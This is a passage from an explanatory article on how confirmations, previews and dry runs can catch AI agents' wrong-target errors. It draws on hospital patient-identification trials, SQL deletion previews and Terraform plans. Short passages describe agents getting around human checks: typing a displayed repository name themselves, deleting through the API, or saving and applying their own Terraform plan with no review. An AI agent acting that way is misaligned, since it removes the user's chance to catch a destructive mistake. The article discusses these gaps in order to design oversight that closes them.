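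Photographs are nevertheless now officially recommended in the United States. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised national guide that rates them "strong", its highest grade for a practice that no law requires. The paper cites a simulation and two quasi-experimental studies in support. A randomised trial would be better evidence, and *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a plan for one.

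The same guide dropped an older recommendation to let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, tested this limit on 3,356 clinicians and found that it did not reduce errors, although it had seemed obvious that several open records would cause mix-ups. Many ideas about how AI agents should ask for confirmation seem just as obvious, and few have been tested in trials.

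Another intervention avoided interrupting users by changing the records. Hospitals used to register newborns under names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". When a 50-bed neonatal unit switched to names like "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent, according to Columbia University. This was also a before-after study, but adding a distinguishing detail to each name would suit the two Danas well. A company could store them as "Dana Lee (Northgate)" and "Dana Lee (Larkfield)", which would improve every prompt that shows their names.

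### What one prevented error costs

If a check adds time t to each session, and e and d are again the error rate and the catch rate, then preventing one error takes 1 / (e × d) sessions and t / (e × d) of staff time.

In the trial, re-entry added 6.6 seconds per session and prevented about 41% of wrong-patient errors. If one session in 1,000 has the wrong patient, preventing one error takes about 2,440 sessions and 4.5 hours of staff time.

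The one in 1,000 figure is only an assumption. The four hospitals recorded 58 events per 100,000 orders in 2009, and converting that to a rate per session requires a further guess. *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012), a summary by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, reports 3,281,544 orders for the trial, or about 3.6 per session. If a clinician in the wrong chart typically cancels and re-enters every order in the session, the rate per session is also 58 per 100,000. If only one order is counted per wrong-chart session, the rate is 3.6 times as high.

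| Wrong sessions per 100,000 | Basis | Sessions per error prevented | Staff time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 2009 rate, all orders in a wrong session counted | 4,200 | 7.7 hours |
| 90 | Approximate rate in the 2019 trial of open records | 2,700 | 5.0 hours |
| 100 | Round assumption | 2,440 | 4.5 hours |
| 211 | 2009 rate, one order per wrong session counted | 1,160 | 2.1 hours |

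The true figure for the 2013 trial is probably in the middle of this range. In the Boston data, sessions averaged nearly five orders and the rate per session was about two and a half times the rate per order, so neither extreme held there.

Green and colleagues calculated that their dialog took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each error it prevented. It was quicker to complete and ran in emergency departments, where errors are more common. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a service that summarises medical research, the error rate fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, and the dialog added an average of 2.1 minutes to a shift, which few clinicians would resent.

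Those events are, by definition, ones the clinician would have corrected within 10 minutes. Judged by them alone, spending 1.5 hours to prevent each one looks absurd. The case for the dialog rests on the errors the measure misses, and Green's data hint that there are many. At 4.2 seconds each, 1.5 hours is about 1,300 dialogs. Clinicians reportedly backed out of one session in 200 because they had the wrong patient, which is six or seven times for every counted event that the dialog prevented. Some of those clinicians would have noticed the mistake before signing the order anyway, but others might never have noticed it.

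An AI agent's base error rate may be quite different. With the 2 percent error rate from the earlier invented example and the hospital values of t and d, preventing one error takes about 13 minutes. At one error in 1,000 actions, it again takes 4.5 hours. At that rate, it makes sense to keep re-entry for actions where a single mistake could waste more than a working day, such as deleting customer records, and to leave it out for most emails.

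### Typing what is already on the screen

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) directly tested the copying version of re-entry in *Your Attention Please*. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to review online games. The third game's site, which the researchers secretly ran, displayed an imitation Windows prompt to install a browser plugin. For some participants, the prompt listed the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" instead of "Microsoft Corporation".

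Several versions of the dialog temporarily blocked the "install" option. One, called Type, required participants to retype the publisher's name, with pasting disabled so that participants couldn't copy the name without reading it. Another, called Swipe, required them to trace along the name with the mouse. Others revealed the name gradually or made people wait for an animation. The researchers expected Type to be "quite annoying" and included it partly to find the maximum benefit of forcing people to look at the name.

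The researchers' preferred blocking designs cut the share of people who took the less safe option by up to half, and people who saw an ordinary dialog did significantly worse in this experiment. In a second experiment, a game asked for permission to read all the user's files. It had fewer participants, and the effects were of similar size.

In another experiment, participants answered the same dialog many times while one field held useless information. Then the field changed and began to matter. People with the blocking designs were two to three times as likely to notice and respond correctly. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 replication by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, varied the number of repetitions. More repetitions cut the share of people who responded to the change by a factor of three with the plain dialog, but made no difference with the two designs that forced people to interact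 with the changing text.

This is the best evidence that typing helps people stay attentive when a prompt appears often, as it will for an agent's users. But the task was artificial and lasted only minutes, so the result doesn't show what happens after months of use.

The misspelt publisher was also an easy case, because nearly everyone knows how to spell "Microsoft" and k was close to 1. Asking users to copy the name can catch this kind of error by accident. Someone who misreads "Miicr0s0ft" and types "Microsoft" has in effect answered from memory, and the software can reject the mismatch. The same could happen if a user shown "larkfield" types "northgate" out of habit, but not with a random ID.

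### Repository names and host names

Typed confirmations are common in software for programmers. GitHub, the site where many of them store code, requires anyone deleting a repository (a project's files and their history) to type its full name. The name appears above the text box, so the user only has to copy it. This stops people who clicked "delete" by accident, and it may help those who have two similar repositories open and are looking at the wrong one. It doesn't help a user who wrongly believes that "billing-old" is the obsolete copy, because they will type that name and delete the repository.

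molly-guard, a small program for Linux servers, uses recall. Administrators often have several terminal windows open, each logged in to a different machine, and may type the shutdown command into the wrong one. When someone gives such a command interactively over a remote login, molly-guard asks for the name of the machine they want to shut down and cancels the command if the answer is wrong. The question doesn't include the name. An administrator who means to restart the test server types "test1", and the live database server stays up. The program takes its name from hacker folklore about a programmer's small daughter, Molly, who pressed a mainframe's emergency switch twice in one day, after which the staff put a cover over it.

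This is a good check for the wrong-environment error, because the administrator enters the name of the intended machine and the software compares it with the actual one. But it has the same weakness as the hospital dialog. Many terminals print the machine's name at the start of every line, and an administrator in a hurry can copy it from there.

No published study appears to have measured how many mistakes either prompt stops, or how many people copy or paste the answer. GitHub would have some of the data, such as how many people open the dialog and then leave, but people may leave for reasons other than having the wrong repository. The closest substitute is the hospital trial, which suggests that a partly copied answer stops about half of the errors that people would otherwise have noticed soon afterwards.

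AI agents can also get past both prompts without the user's input. An agent that controls a web browser can read the repository's name and type it into the box, and one that deletes the repository through GitHub's programming interface bypasses the box. Molly-guard doesn't prompt an agent that runs a shutdown command from a script with no interactive login. For re-entry to confirm the user's intent, the software around the model has to ask the user for the target's details through a channel the model can't write to, and compare the answer with the actual target.

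### How the hospital results carry over

In hospitals, wrong-patient orders happen when a clinician knows who the patient should be but selects the wrong one by mistake. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of 15 papers, cites one study in which interruptions caused over 80 percent of these orders and picking a neighbouring entry caused about 10 percent. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, mentions a review of more than 1,500 wrong-patient orders in which only 3.2 percent involved names that sounded alike.

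An agent's errors are nearly the opposite. Nobody interrupts the agent, and it picks the wrong Dana because two records fit the same words. Initials and sex distinguish two random patients most of the time, but they don't help tell apart two people who came up in the same search. So the software has to choose its question after the lookup, while a hospital can ask the same three things every time.

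An agent's user may also know less about the target than a clinician does. A clinician has usually met the patient, which is why photographs are so promising there. Someone who tells an agent to "email the new contact at Northgate" may not know the contact's surname, let alone their face. A photograph in a banner also helps only if someone looks at the record while working, and an agent's user sees the record only if a prompt shows it.

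In one respect, recall may work better with agents, because the user gave the instruction in words and seldom has the record open to copy from. If the prompt hides the answer, the user has to answer about the person they had in mind. This can even catch some mistaken requests. For example, someone who typed "Dana" but was thinking of Dan will name Dan's company, which won't match Dana's record.

Re-entry doesn't help with the attachment, and it can't detect a call that changes after the user answers. For the deletion, it would be useful to ask "About how many customers do you expect to delete?" before showing any number. The user would answer about 40, and the software could stop when it found 1,204. Few people know the exact number, so the software should accept anything within, say, a factor of two. A user who doesn't know roughly how many test customers exist can't answer and needs to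 see the records instead.

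## Previewing the records an action will affect

A preview shows the records an action would affect, as a count, a sample or a full list, so the user has something to recognise. For example, a user who doesn't know how many test customers exist can still see that Hartley Motors, listed in the preview, isn't one of them.

### Making the preview

Before a deletion, the software runs the agent's search without deleting anything and shows the matching records. The example below is in SQL, the language most business databases use to search and change records. The agent's filter, the condition that decides which records match, is shortened to the two fields that matter.

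```sql
CREATE TEMP TABLE preview AS
  SELECT id, name, notes, last_order
  FROM customers
  WHERE name ILIKE '%test%' OR notes ILIKE '%test%';

SELECT count(*) FROM preview;   -- 1204

-- only after the user approves:
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM preview);
```

The percent signs stand for any run of characters, so the filter matches "latest". The first command reads the customer table and saves the 1,204 matches in a temporary table. The interface can then show the count, some of the rows or all of them. If the user approves, the last command deletes the customers whose IDs are in the temporary table.

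If the agent runs the filter again when it deletes, the results may have changed since the preview. Suppose a colleague writes "sent latest price list" in another customer's notes while the user is reading. The second search then finds 1,205 customers, and the agent deletes one that the user never saw. Deleting by saved IDs prevents this, but a record on the list may also have changed. The colleague might turn a dummy entry into a real customer during the same minute, and its ID would still be on the list. The agent should therefore delete only records whose IDs were saved and that still match the filter.

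The other way to make a preview is to run the real deletion inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards as a whole.

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE name ILIKE '%test%' OR notes ILIKE '%test%';
-- the database reports: DELETE 1204
ROLLBACK;
```

ROLLBACK discards the deletion, and using COMMIT instead would make it permanent. This trial run can reveal things that a search can't, such as a rule against deleting customers with unpaid invoices. But the reported number covers only the customer table. If the database automatically deletes a customer's orders too, the software has to count the orders before and after the deletion, inside the transaction, to find out how many would be deleted.

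A transaction used to rehearse a deletion shouldn't stay open while a person decides, because the database locks the affected rows and colleagues who try to edit them have to wait. The software can instead roll back at once, show the result, and delete the records by their saved IDs after approval. Rolling back can't recall an email that another program sent in response to the deletion. Server management tools offer similar rehearsals, as plans and dry-run modes.

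### Counts, samples and lists

The three forms of preview help catch different mistakes. In the table below, the first filter is the agent's. The second matches only names containing "test", which include the 40 dummy entries and one real client, Testa Ceramics. The third is for a larger company with over a thousand dummy entries. All the numbers are invented, and the reading times assume one second per row.

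| What the filter catches | Count | Random sample of 10 | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,204 customers, 1,164 of them real | Looks wrong to anyone who expects about 40 | Practically certain to include a real customer | The first few rows are enough |
| 41 customers, 1 of them real | Looks right | 24% chance of including the real one | 41 seconds to read |
| 1,200 customers, 24 of them real | Looks right to anyone who expects about 1,200 | 18% chance of including a real one | 20 minutes to read |

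A count takes a second to read, but it reveals a wrong scope only to users who know what number to expect. The interface can give other users a rough expectation by also showing the total. "Delete 1,204 of 1,950 customers" should worry people who have never thought about how many test customers there are. The total doesn't help users notice a single extra record like Testa Ceramics, since 41 of 1,950 looks as harmless as 40.

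For a sample, let w be the share of wrong records among those the filter caught and s the number of records shown. Each record drawn at random is a right one with probability 1 − w, so all s of them are right with probability (1 − w)^s. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong record is therefore

1 − (1 − w)^s

With w at 2 percent and s at 10, this is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. A 95 percent chance would take 149 records, and hardly anyone will read 149 records before clicking a button. (The formula is for long lists. For the 41 customers, the chance is simply 10 in 41.)

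The user also has to recognise the wrong record. If users recognise only half of the wrong records they see, the 2 percent becomes in effect 1 percent, and a user who checks the sample of ten will catch the mistake only about 10 percent of the time. A sample with no wrong records is also weak evidence that the full list is correct. If 26 percent of the records were wrong, a sample of ten would still include none of them about one time in twenty, so a user who sees ten dummy entries out of 1,200 can't be confident that fewer than 300 real customers are on the list.

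Random samples are good at showing that a filter is badly wrong but poor at finding a few exceptions. A full list can show every exception, but people have to read it. That is reasonable to expect for short lists, so an interface might show every name for up to about 50 records and use another method for longer lists.

### Putting the likely mistakes first

The interface can sort a long list so that likely mistakes appear first. A dummy customer has presumably never bought anything, so sorting by the date of the last order, newest first, brings real customers to the top. In the third case above, if all 24 real customers have orders and none of the dummies do, the first ten rows are all mistakes. Ten rows drawn at random would have contained at least one mistake 18 percent of the time.

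Software can find mistaken matches by looking for records that differ from the rest of the list, but only when mistakes are rare. In the agent's deletion, 1,164 of the 1,204 matches are real customers, so the unusual records are the test entries. Showing those first would fill the screen with test entries and falsely reassure the user. Sorting by what the user could lose, such as recent orders or money owed, doesn't depend on which kind of record is in the majority.

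Grouping takes less reading still. The interface can divide the matches according to the field that matched:

| Where "test" appears | Customers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the name | 41 | Test Customer 07 |
| Only in the notes | 1,163 | Hartley Motors: "sent latest price list" |

The second of this table's two rows shows the size of the mistake and its cause. Testa Ceramics is still hidden in the group of 41, but that group is short enough to list. Grouping works here because the error is in the filter. If the agent had picked records one by one, there might be no pattern to show.

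A user who spots the problem needs a way to fix it. *Speculative Ad-hoc Querying* (2025) describes SpeQL, a system that previews a query's result while the user is still writing it. In the paper's worked example, the preview helps the user notice that part of the query needs another condition. The system then reuses results it has already computed to update the display quickly. This example illustrates the design and isn't a test on users. A deletion prompt could similarly let the user untick "notes" and see the count fall from 1,204 to 41.

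### Whether people notice a wrong result

All of this assumes that people notice a wrong record in a preview. The closest evidence comes from tools that turn a plain-English question into a database query or small program, run it and show the answer. Their mistakes resemble an agent's, because the query often runs without an error but selects the wrong records. The tasks are safer, since users are asking questions rather than deleting records.

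In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), an extended version of a 2023 study, Ning, Tian and colleagues gave 26 people SQL queries that translation models had got wrong. Each person had 45 minutes and worked through 22 queries on average, with one of three aids or none.

| Aid | Queries repaired correctly | Mean time per correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| None, the user edits the SQL | 55% | 110 s |
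| Step-by-step explanation with the result of each step | 56% | 111 s |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 s |
| Chatbot that asks about doubtful parts | 53% | 129 s |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and time (p = 0.52) could easily be due to chance. Half the participants still ranked the step-by-step version as the most useful, and people with little SQL experience used it far more than the experts did. One participant said they noticed the error because the result was empty, but a deletion that matches too many customers would not produce that warning.

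This experiment is a better test of whether people can fix a faulty query than of whether they notice the fault. Every query was faulty, and a tutorial had taught participants how to fix errors. The researchers also excluded the cases, less than 10 percent of the data, in which someone clicked "Next" without changing the query, as a person who mistook a faulty query for a correct one would have done.

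In *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a tool called STEPS, which turns a query into a numbered list of plain English steps in the order the database carries them out. When the user rewrites a step, the tool changes only the matching part of the query. Twenty-four people used STEPS and two rival tools, with ten minutes and eight tasks for each. On average, they solved 5.7 tasks with STEPS, 3.5 with a tool that offers drop-down corrections and 1.7 with one that asks yes/no questions. People who had never used SQL did about as well as experts.

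Tasks that people finished but got wrong are more relevant here, because someone accepted a faulty query. They made up 14 percent of finished tasks with STEPS, 32 percent with the drop-downs and 43 percent with the yes/no questions. But participants weren't allowed to edit the SQL directly, so the study doesn't show whether STEPS beats plain editing, which none of the aids in Ning's study could beat. The researchers were also testing their own tool, and they had to rebuild one of the competing tools themselves.

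An explanation in words can leave people unaware of the problem with the test customers. The step "Keep the customers whose name or notes contain 'test'" is accurate, but it sounds so much like the request that many people would agree to it. They would only realize that it also matches "latest" when they saw the records. In a pilot study of STEPS, the three participants had to go through the database by hand to make sense of the explanations. *SQLucid* (2024) addresses this by linking each explanation to the data it refers to.

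In a 30-person study, participants got 85 percent of tasks right with SQLucid, compared with 67 and 56 percent with the same two systems that STEPS was tested against. The SQLucid result is almost the same as the 86 percent for STEPS. The two studies had different participants, so the similarity doesn't prove that showing the data adds nothing, but there is no measured gain from it.

### A wrong count that looks right

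Spreadsheet users had a similar problem in an experiment reported in *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023). A language model turned their typed requests into Python code, which they never saw. One task was to count how often New Orleans had won the Super Bowl. For some participants, the code instead counted the Super Bowls played in New Orleans, and the screen showed the resulting number.

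Half of the 24 participants also saw the code restated in words they could have typed themselves, such as "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans". One of them said this line showed at once why the answer was wrong. In another task, the model often applied only one or two of the three conditions. People who saw the restatement were more likely to recognise a partial answer and build on it.

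However, everyone finished every task, and the groups didn't differ significantly in time or number of attempts. The tables had 20 to 30 rows, so people in either group could check the answer by looking. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can verify every row of a large dataset, which is where a restatement might matter most. For the deletion, the best display probably shows both the filter in words and the records it matched.

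Newer models haven't removed the problem. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, tested a commercial tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, since overtaken by newer models. Twenty people who knew SQL each answered 12 questions. Half of the people used the tool, and the other half wrote queries by hand. The tool's users took 31 percent less time per question but got 46 percent right, compared with 64 percent for those writing by hand. The gap in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points if one session is excluded because the tool kept timing out.

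Of the 65 wrong answers from the tool's users, 34 came from queries that ran without error and returned something plausible. The clearest case was the question "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten users submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also matched Abigail Adams and Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. This is the "latest" mistake again, and 39 is believable to anyone who doesn't know the answer. A list of the 39 names would fit on one screen, where users could see that it wrongly included Abigail Adams.

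People's confidence also didn't reliably indicate whether their answers were right. Among the four users of the tool whose recordings were clear enough to analyse, 10 of the 23 tasks on which they said something approving ended in a wrong answer. Ipeirotis and Zheng conclude that they can't tell how often people catch a query that is wrong but gives no error, and they propose planting such queries and counting how many people catch.

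The tool previewed the query but not the records. It showed the SQL beside the question and displayed the results only after the user pressed "Run". This order is harmless for a question. In a similar tool with permission to delete, pressing "Run" would delete the records, and the user would have approved the filter without seeing which customers it matched.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a user hover over a figure in a chatbot's answer about website visits and see the steps behind it, such as keeping only mobile visitors from South Africa and counting how many of them reached the checkout. In one experiment, 90 people judged claims, some of which the researchers had made wrong, for example by leaving a filter out of the calculation. People who saw the steps and results rated the wrong claims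 as less accurate than people who saw code or no explanation did.

In another experiment, with 90 people and only correct claims, the steps raised ratings compared with no explanation, so they don't just make people suspicious of everything. But the interface in the first experiment also marked inconsistencies in red, which may explain much of the effect, and an agent that has misunderstood a request usually has no inconsistencies to mark. The participants also gave ratings, and a low rating is weaker evidence than a cancelled deletion.

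People working alongside an agent do miss some small errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants used an agent that operates a computer, and 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to the end had a wrong outcome. That figure combines the agent's mistakes with the participants' failure to correct them, so it doesn't show what share of errors people catch. None of these experiments measured that share for a preview of a bulk deletion, and none tested sorting or grouping.

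### Previews of edits

A preview of a deletion only has to list the records. If the agent is changing values, for example by raising the prices of 300 products, the preview also has to show each new value. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest version with eight people. An agent in Microsoft Excel worked through a restocking task one step at a time, described each step and highlighted every cell it affected.

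The participants liked the steps but couldn't check them from the highlighting alone. It showed which values had changed, but four of the eight participants complained that the calculation behind the values was hidden. Participants could click on a cell to see its formula, but they couldn't do this for every cell in a large range.

PISTA, the finished spreadsheet system from Sabouri and colleagues, shows the formula and the range of data it draws on beside the highlighted cells. It stops only when the agent changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps, because stopping for every small operation had annoyed people. The researchers report that users in a 16-person test found errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed.

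PISTA stops after each step, so the change is already in the spreadsheet when the user looks. That is acceptable if the user can restore an earlier version of the file, but for the customer database, the preview has to come before the change. A row such as "Desk lamp, $40 → $42" with the rule "price × 1.05" above the list would let the user check one line and the formula. Exceptions to the rule would still need sorting, perhaps by the size of the change, so that a lamp going from $40 to $4,200 appears first.

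### Which errors previews catch

Previews are best at catching the wrong scope, since a count, a sample or a grouped list can each expose it. They can also reveal individual wrong records if the list is short or the mistakes come first. For a single email, a preview is just the full address and the details beside it, so it gives the user no extra help in telling the two Danas apart.

A preview can show that a request was mistaken, for example if the accounts department used the supposed dummy entries yesterday. It reveals wrong content when it displays the new values or the message. It reveals mismatched identifiers only if the list includes them, and a wrong environment only if the database's name appears above the list. A preview does not stop an agent from sending a different command after the approval.

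A preview can't show records that the search missed. If an agent is deleting dummy entries and misses one called "Sample Ltd", the omission hardly matters, because the entry can be deleted later. It matters much more if the agent is sending a safety notice to everyone who bought a faulty product. In that case, the interface should also show records that nearly matched, such as customers who bought the same model in a different colour.

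## Plan, review, apply: dry runs in infrastructure tools

Some tools for managing servers save the changes they preview and then make exactly those changes. The best-known example is HashiCorp's Terraform, which programmers use to create, change and delete servers, networks and databases rented from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS).

### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform works from a configuration, the real system and a state file. The configuration is a set of text files that describe what should exist, such as one customer database and two web servers. The real system is whatever currently exists at AWS. The state file is Terraform's record of which real object belongs to each entry in the configuration. For example, it binds the entry `aws_db_instance.customers` to the ID of one particular database. With the wrong state file, the same entry can lead to a different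 database or to none.

The command `terraform plan` makes no changes. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the existing remote objects to bring the state up to date, compares the configuration with that state, and proposes the changes that would make the real system match the configuration. The plan lists what will happen to each resource, Terraform's term for an item it manages. After a person reads and approves the plan, `terraform apply` makes the changes. An agent may edit the configuration and run these commands, but Terraform computes the plan, not the language model.

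### A replacement among harmless updates

Suppose a user at the small software company tells an agent, "Turn on encryption for the customer database and change the owner label on everything to platform." The agent edits the configuration and runs `terraform plan`. This invented output is slightly shortened:

```
  # aws_cloudwatch_log_group.app will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_cloudwatch_log_group" "app" {
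      ~ tags = { "Owner" = "ops" -> "platform" }
    }

  # aws_db_instance.customers must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
      ~ endpoint          = "customers.eu.example" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
      ~ tags              = { "Owner" = "ops" -> "platform" }
    }

  # aws_instance.web will be updated in-place
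  ~ resource "aws_instance" "web" {
      ~ tags = { "Owner" = "ops" -> "platform" }
    }

  # aws_s3_bucket.contracts will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_s3_bucket" "contracts" {
      ~ tags = { "Owner" = "ops" -> "platform" }
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 3 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A tilde (`~`) marks a change to an existing resource, `+` a new one and `-` a deletion. `-/+` means that Terraform will destroy the resource and then create a replacement. AWS can't switch on encryption for an existing database of this kind, so to make the security improvement the user asked for, Terraform would delete the customer database, including its records, and create an empty one.

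The summary line counts the replacement under both "add" and "destroy" but doesn't show which resource will be replaced. Three of the four entries are label changes, and a real plan might have forty label changes. "1 to destroy" is a useful clue for a reader who expects no deletions, but they still have to find the entry.

Even a small edit can make Terraform replace a resource. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the user adds one secret value to the settings, and the plan proposes to destroy and recreate the resource that uses it. The tutorial also shows how to export a plan in a machine-readable format, which lists a replacement as the actions "delete" and "create". A confirmation interface could use these actions to put deletions first: "Destroys the database 'customers' and creates an empty one. Also changes 3 labels."

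The plan shows the deletion, which a yes/no prompt such as "Turn on encryption and update the labels?" would leave out. It can therefore help users catch a wrong scope or a consequence they didn't know their request would have. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often reviewers notice such a line in a plan.

### Saved plans and stale plans

What a reviewer's approval covers depends on how someone runs the apply step.

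| Command | When Terraform computes the plan | Does it wait for a "yes"? |
|---|---|---|
| `terraform apply` | At that moment | Yes, after printing the plan |
| `terraform apply -auto-approve` | At that moment | No |
| `terraform plan -out tfplan`, then `terraform apply tfplan` | At the first command | No, because passing the file counts as approval |

Plain `terraform apply` works well when one person reads the plan and answers straight away. If a team reviewed a plan the day before, the new plan may contain changes they haven't seen. With a saved plan, Terraform makes only the changes in the file.

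A saved plan file doesn't prove that anyone read it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing the plan file as approval, so an agent that can run both `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` can save a plan and apply it a second later. To make review compulsory, a company has to give the agent read-only credentials and keep the credentials that can make changes in a separate system that waits for a person to approve the plan.

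Terraform also checks whether a saved plan is out of date. A reply in kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains how. Every saved version of the state has a lineage, which is set once at the start of a series of versions, and a serial, a number that goes up with each new version. The plan file records both. When someone applies the plan, Terraform fetches the latest state and stops unless both match exactly.

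This is stricter than the method described earlier for deleting customers, where the software saves the IDs and checks each record again. If a colleague has changed a label on an unrelated server, the whole plan is stale and somebody has to make and read a new one. Suppose colleagues apply changes at random at an average rate of r per hour, and a plan waits t hours for review. The chance that it is stale by then is

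1 − e^(−r × t)

With two changes per eight-hour day (r = 0.25 per hour) and a four-hour wait, the chance of at least one other change during the wait is 63 percent. With a ten-minute wait, it is 4 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why slow reviews of a busy system make people reread nearly the same plan, which encourages habituation. Splitting the system into smaller state files lowers r for each one.

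The staleness check compares versions of the state file and doesn't inspect the real system. If a colleague changes the database by hand on the AWS website while the reviewer is reading the plan, the state file stays the same and Terraform still accepts it. HashiCorp recommends making sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform, at least for teams that use automatic approval.

Agents that edit code face a similar problem with stale targets. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 640 edits to 224 files. Edits that gave a line number damaged 99.1 percent of the files when the text had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed cleanly with an error when the text wasn't where it should be. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7 percent of the time, presumably because several functions in a file can share a name.

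### Where the plan and the result differ

The new database's network address appears in the invented plan as "(known after apply)" because AWS assigns it only once the database exists. Values like this are usually harmless, but they can make a plan less accurate when other changes depend on them. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that listed two changes when the apply made only one. The plan depended on data that Terraform would read only during the apply, so it included a change that turned out to be unnecessary. Listing extra changes does no damage, but it teaches people that some lines in a plan don't matter.

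A plan can also look fine and then fail. The blogger johnoct (2026) lists things that `terraform plan` doesn't check, including AWS's limits on the size of access policies, the length of names and the number of resources in an account. Exceeding one causes an error when AWS rejects the request. In *Legacy Dev Forum Posts*, from the call-centre software company Genesys, a user reports a plan that would have added a standard reply to a library that already held the maximum of 200. In another thread, *Terraform apply says 0 to destroy but then plan errors*, a user had a plan with 72 resources to add and none to destroy. It failed because the user had deleted an old secret of the same name by hand, and AWS had not yet finally removed it.

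Such a failure can leave the job half done, since Terraform has no equivalent of a database's ROLLBACK. If the 40th of 72 additions fails, the earlier ones still exist. When Terraform replaces a resource, it normally destroys the old one first, so if creating the new database fails because its name is too long, the company could be left with no database.

HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise* describes plans that propose to create resources that already exist, because Terraform's credentials didn't allow it to read them. HashiCorp also warns that the option `-refresh=false`, which saves time by not reading the real system, can make the plan incomplete or wrong.

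Plans don't show everything that Terraform finds, either. According to IBM's Terraform support pages, versions 0.15.4 to 1.1 reported every change made outside Terraform, while newer versions report only those related to the proposed changes. This makes the plan shorter and easier to read, but a reviewer won't learn from it about unrelated changes that a colleague made by hand.

### Who computes the preview

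Most of these failures happen because Terraform computes the plan on the client, the machine where the user runs it. It reads the current facts from AWS but predicts what AWS will do with a request. The predictions come from providers, plugins that each handle one service. According to HashiCorp's *Plan Modification*, a provider can fill in values it knows in advance and mark resources that Terraform must replace. If the provider is wrong about a replacement, the plan's `-/+` symbol will be wrong too.

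Other tools divide the work differently.

| Preview | Who computes it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| `terraform plan` | The client, after reading the target system | Limits and rules that only the service applies |
| kubectl, client-side dry run | The client alone | Anything the server would add or reject |
| `kubectl diff` and server-side dry run | The target system | Whether the machines can run the result |
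| CloudFormation change set | AWS, which also makes the changes | Whether the update will succeed |
| PowerShell `-WhatIf` | The command itself, on the client | Whatever the command's programmer left out |

Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines, and people control it with the `kubectl` command. `kubectl diff` sends a proposed change to the Kubernetes server as a dry run. The server checks permissions, fills in default values and applies the organisation's own rules, exactly as it would for a real request, but doesn't store the result. kubectl then prints how this result differs from the current configuration. The preview can still miss problems that arise later. For example, if the new version of a program needs more memory than any machine has, the server will accept the change but the program won't start.

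CloudFormation is AWS's alternative to Terraform. The user submits a changed template, and AWS returns a change set, a list of the resources it would add, modify or remove. For each modification, the list shows whether AWS will, might or won't replace the resource. When someone executes a change set, AWS deletes the other change sets for the same group of resources because they are out of date, much as Terraform rejects a stale plan. An ordinary change set compares the new template with the old one, so it can miss changes people made by hand.

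PowerShell, Microsoft's command language for administrators, has the simplest dry run. Adding `-WhatIf` to a command makes it print the action and the target instead of carrying out the action. For example, `Remove-Item *.log -WhatIf` lists every matching file. When the target is a folder, however, the preview names only the folder, even if it contains thousands of files. A script run with `-WhatIf` may also still run other programs it calls.

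Many coding agents have a plan mode that resembles these tools but works differently. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which a model studies the code and writes a plan, and the user approves it or asks for a revision. After approval, the agent gets full access to its tools and works through the steps. Reading the plan helps the user spot a misunderstood request, but the model wrote it, and nothing limits the agent to the changes in the plan. If the plan says "remove the old test customers", the user learns no more than from a yes/no prompt.

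A model can also predict what a website will do. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey, describes a web agent that, before clicking "Purchase", has a model predict the next page to see whether it shows an error or an unintended charge. The agent can then decide not to click. Showing the predicted page to a user as a preview would be risky, because the shop's server didn't generate it and the real total may be different.

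### The right plan for the wrong environment

Companies often use one configuration for several environments, such as a European system, an American one and a copy for testing. A database such as `aws_db_instance.customers` has the same name in each environment, so the plans can be almost identical. A reviewer can therefore approve an accurate plan for the wrong database.

HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* mentions two ways changes can be applied to the wrong target. Terraform can't tell whether the credentials for the plan and the apply belong to the same account. The `TF_WORKSPACE` environment variable also overrides the user's choice of state, so someone who forgets they set it can apply changes to the wrong one. Terraform's interactive prompt names the chosen workspace unless it is the default, but people who apply a saved plan never see that prompt.

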